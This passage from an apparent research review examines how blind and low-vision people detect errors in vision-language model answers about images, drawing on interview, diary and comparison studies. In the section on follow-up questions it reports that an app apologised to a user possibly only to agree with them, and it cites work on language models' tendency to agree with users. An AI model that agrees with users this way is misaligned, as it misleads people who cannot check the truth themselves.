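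With a vision-language model, the program would need another source of rival answers. It could prompt the model for alternatives, or collect several answers to the same question and merge those with the same meaning. Either method could miss the right answer. For example, if the model always calls a bathtub a toilet, the program would not look for a picture of a bathtub.

The counter-example images that Alipour, Ray and colleagues retrieved for VQA had the opposite effect from the rival examples in the bird study. They helped users predict the system's right answers but not its errors. This may be because the VQA users made a prediction about a new photograph, while people in the bird study compared the rival examples directly with the picture whose label they were judging. An interface that explains a single answer would be closer to the bird study.

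Showing rival examples would also lead users to reject some right answers. At the rates from the bird study, the examples would do more harm than good for a system that is right 90 percent of the time, unless errors were especially serious. A designer could reduce this problem by showing them only when there is some reason for doubt, such as low confidence or an answer that changes when the program rephrases the question. The system would be wrong more often in those cases, so the extra caution would be better justified. None of these experiments tested this approach.

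## How people check answers about images they cannot see

Blind people can't use heatmaps, counter-example images or photographs of similar hydrants, because they have to be seen. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that visual explanations make it even harder for blind people to check an AI system's output. A screen reader can read related questions and answers aloud, but a blind user can't compare them with the photograph. She can only check whether an answer fits the system's other answers and what she knows from touch, memory or other people.

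People who cannot see an image often miss errors when they check answers about it. In one experiment, blind and low-vision people noticed about half of an object-recognition app's errors. In another, they flagged more errors in AI image descriptions when they could compare several descriptions. Neither experiment used related questions retrieved by a program.

### Touch, memory and other people

In September and October 2023, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States, all but one of them totally blind, for *Misfitting With AI* (2024). All 26 used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text and describes scenes. Seven also used Be My AI, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs and answer follow-up questions.

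Participants usually caught errors using information from outside the picture. An app described one package as a possible ice pop or ice cream bar, but its owner could feel corn on the cob under the cellophane. A regular customer at a bar knew it didn't sell the brands that Be My AI listed. Another participant used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, called the number to check it, and reached the school counsellor instead.

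Background knowledge can also make people doubt correct answers. When Be My AI reported a vending machine in a school staff room, the participant was suspicious because they had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that it was there. Some mistakes sound plausible, as when Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st, when the date was January 10th.

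People reported similar habits in later interviews. The 14 Be My AI users in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) often turned to human help or their own strategies. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), people found checking easiest when they already knew the subject, and one caught a measurement error that way without a warning from the system. But people in interviews mostly report errors they noticed, so the interviews can't show how many they missed.

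### How many errors go unnoticed

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how often 12 blind and low-vision people noticed recognition errors at home. Each person photographed 15 grocery products twice with an app built for the study and said whether each label it gave was right. The app used an older image classifier, not a vision-language model. It made an average of 7.33 errors per person in 30 trials, and participants noticed 49 percent of them. They rejected correct labels less than once per person on average.

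Everyday checking is probably harder than checking in this study, because participants could hold each product and had heard the list of 15 possible products beforehand. Even so, they could not easily tell Coca-Cola from Diet Coke by touch. In the second round, participants were less sure of their judgements, mainly because the app had given inconsistent labels to similar objects, but they did not catch significantly more errors. The inconsistency apparently made them doubt the app without helping them identify the wrong labels.

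People may also overestimate their ability to spot errors. Before the task, participants discussed the apps they normally used, and in half of these cases they disagreed that errors were hard to identify. One of the others said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app in daily life for two weeks in late 2024. The app used GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to describe each photograph in one sentence and then answer any questions the user asked. The researchers later checked the descriptions and answers against the photographs.

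The app's descriptions were reliable, with no invented details in 91.8 percent of cases, but its answers were much less so. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, and 122 of the app's replies (22.2 percent) were wholly or partly wrong. Among the questions the app answered, the error rate was 26 percent. A user who judged the app by its descriptions would trust its answers too much.

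Reading text caused the most trouble, with false information in the replies to 54 of 156 questions. Some replies gave a plausible but wrong address, cooking time or medicine dose (100 mg instead of 200 mg). One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, and the app answered that none was visible, but a friend who could see the cheese found mould.

Participants gave low trust ratings to only 26 of their 446 completed diary entries, typically when they had acted on the information straight away or asked a sighted person. Each rating covered a whole entry, which could contain several answers, so the ratings can't be compared directly with the 122 wrong replies. Still, the gap suggests many errors went unnoticed. All the participants were experienced users of such apps. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to notice without sight.

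### Asking the same assistant another question

Participants in the diary study asked follow-up questions in 375 of their 551 entries. They thought of these questions themselves, usually to get more information rather than to test an earlier answer. Only 104 of the 549 answerable questions were what Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call verification questions, and participants asked many of those to check something in the world, such as whether they were wearing a mask properly. The app answered 68.3 percent of the verification questions correctly.

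A check with that accuracy provides only modest evidence. Suppose that 74 percent of a system's first answers are right, and that a yes/no follow-up is right 68 percent of the time, whether or not the first answer was right. If the two answers agree, the chance that the first is right rises to about 86 percent. If they conflict, it falls to about 57 percent, so a user who rejected every contradicted answer would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

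This calculation is optimistic because one misreading of the picture can affect both answers. The app also sent GPT-4o the whole conversation with every new question, so an early mistake became part of the input for later answers. The classifier that Ray and colleagues used did not receive the original answer as input. Starting a new chat for each question would keep earlier mistakes out of the input, but GPT-4o could still misread the picture in the same way each time.

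Two cases from Alharbi and colleagues show that a follow-up may reveal little about whether an answer is right. Be My AI described a participant's white cane as a "hiking pole". The participant asked whether it was a hiking pole, a blind cane or a white cane, and the app still called it a hiking pole. In the case of the wrong phone extension, the user told the app that the number was wrong, and it apologised. A user who didn't already know the truth could have learned little from either reply, because the app repeated its mistake in the first case and may have apologised only to agree with the user in the second. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite earlier work on language models' tendency to agree with users.

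People also retake the photograph or try a second app. The second app doesn't receive the first one's answers, so its reply is more independent. But when a participant photographed a room with two apps, one app reported a clock and the other a hat, and the participant could not tell which, if either, was right.

### Comparing nine descriptions

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested whether comparing answers helps blind people find errors. They asked three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to describe each of nine images three times. The 15 blind participants, six of whom had some light perception, then had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

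Each participant received a single description for three images and a list of all nine descriptions for another three. For the rest, a program combined the nine into one description that included the variations, plus a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. The table gives totals for 45 viewings in each condition. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and exclude matters of opinion and irrelevant comments.

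| | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Justified flags (%) | 78 | 80 | 88 |
| Average reliability rating (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged far more claims when they could compare descriptions, and their flags were justified at least as often, so they were evidently not just flagging more claims at random.

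However, nine descriptions usually contain more wrong claims than one. If a single description correctly calls a chair red, a list might add "pink" and "magenta", giving participants two errors to flag. Chen and colleagues report that participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined version as with one description, but not how many wrong claims each condition contained, so the share that participants caught is unknown. The 4.9 figure probably overstates how much better people would become at finding the errors in any one answer. A fairer test would show everyone the same main description, give only some people the alternatives, and count the errors found in the main description.

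When participants saw one description, the reasons they gave for their judgments were mostly about style. Thirteen of their 24 flags were about missing detail and five were about hedging. One participant trusted a description of a bar chart because it sounded factual, although that image was among those that produced the most factual errors. When participants saw several descriptions, they used inconsistency as a cue for 209 of 219 flags. This sometimes misled them. One participant doubted a correct claim about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions.

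Agreement between models can be falsely reassuring. One participant felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed, but comparing descriptions cannot reveal a mistake that all nine share. The published counts don't show how common such mistakes were. Using models from three companies probably made shared mistakes less common than asking one model nine times would have. Chen and colleagues also chose difficult or ambiguous images, on which models were likely to disagree.

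Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too long. A screen reader reads one description at a time, so the listener has to remember the earlier ones. Eleven ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements as their favourite format. Hearing five related questions and answers after every reply could be similarly tiring, and a short statement of any conflict might work better.

The study did not test related questions, because all the descriptions of an image came from the same prompt. But Chen and colleagues give an example of how much wording can matter. Gemini answered that some clothes didn't really match, but when asked whether they went well together, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

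### Check questions written by a program

The experiment by He and colleagues comes closest to testing questions chosen by a system, although its program writes yes/no questions to check each explanation instead of retrieving existing questions. Three experts reviewed 210 of these questions and the checking model's answers. They judged 95.2 percent of the questions to be properly based on the explanation and image, and 95.0 percent of the answers they could evaluate to be correct. Both figures are much higher than the 68.3 percent in the diary study, perhaps because the questions were simpler or the photographs clearer.

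The questions can also miss a mistake because the program is instructed to ask only about details that the explanation mentions, and to avoid questions for which "no" would confirm the explanation. If an explanation mentions a toilet but not a bathtub, the program can ask whether there is a toilet, but it shouldn't ask whether there is a bathtub. A retrieved question might ask about a bathtub.

The participants were also crowd workers rather than a sample of blind people. For each dataset and condition, 30 workers each judged ten answers without seeing the images. Half of the answers were wrong. The workers couldn't touch the objects and knew nothing else about the scene, whereas a blind person asking about a bottle may be holding it. Blind users might already catch some of the same errors by touch, so the reduction in overreliance could be smaller for them. He and colleagues call for extensive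 testing with blind and low-vision people.

### The user's questions and the system's

None of these studies gave blind or low-vision people related questions retrieved by a system, so they provide no direct evidence that such questions would help them. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no earlier work had helped blind users generate and compare model responses efficiently. The nearest precedent they describe is GenAssist, a tool for blind people who create images with AI. Its repeated descriptions sometimes accidentally exposed contradictions.

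An advantage of users thinking of their own questions is that they know what they can check. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some descriptions called a medicine bottle square and others round, and one participant pointed out that he could tell which was right if he were holding the bottle. A blind user can ask about a detail she already knows, and a wrong answer gives her reason to doubt the system's other answers about the photograph. A right answer is weaker evidence that the others are right, because a system can get the bottle's shape right and still misread the dose.

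Retrieved questions don't require the user to suspect an error first. Someone who hears a plausible dose has little reason to ask anything else. Asking also takes effort. In the diary study, participants asked nothing further in 176 of 551 entries. Some only wanted a quick overview, while others found repeated prompting slow or didn't want to dictate questions in public. Exploring an image by touch can also reveal more without a typed question. *Beyond Being Accurate* describes an earlier study of a system called ImageExplorer, in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image in layers by touch than when they read captions. But being more sceptical doesn't necessarily mean people can tell which answers are wrong.

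Sighted crowd workers wrote the questions in VQA v2, so VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people, would probably be a better place to retrieve questions that blind users want answered. The program would still need to favour questions about properties the user can check by hand, such as shape, size and texture.
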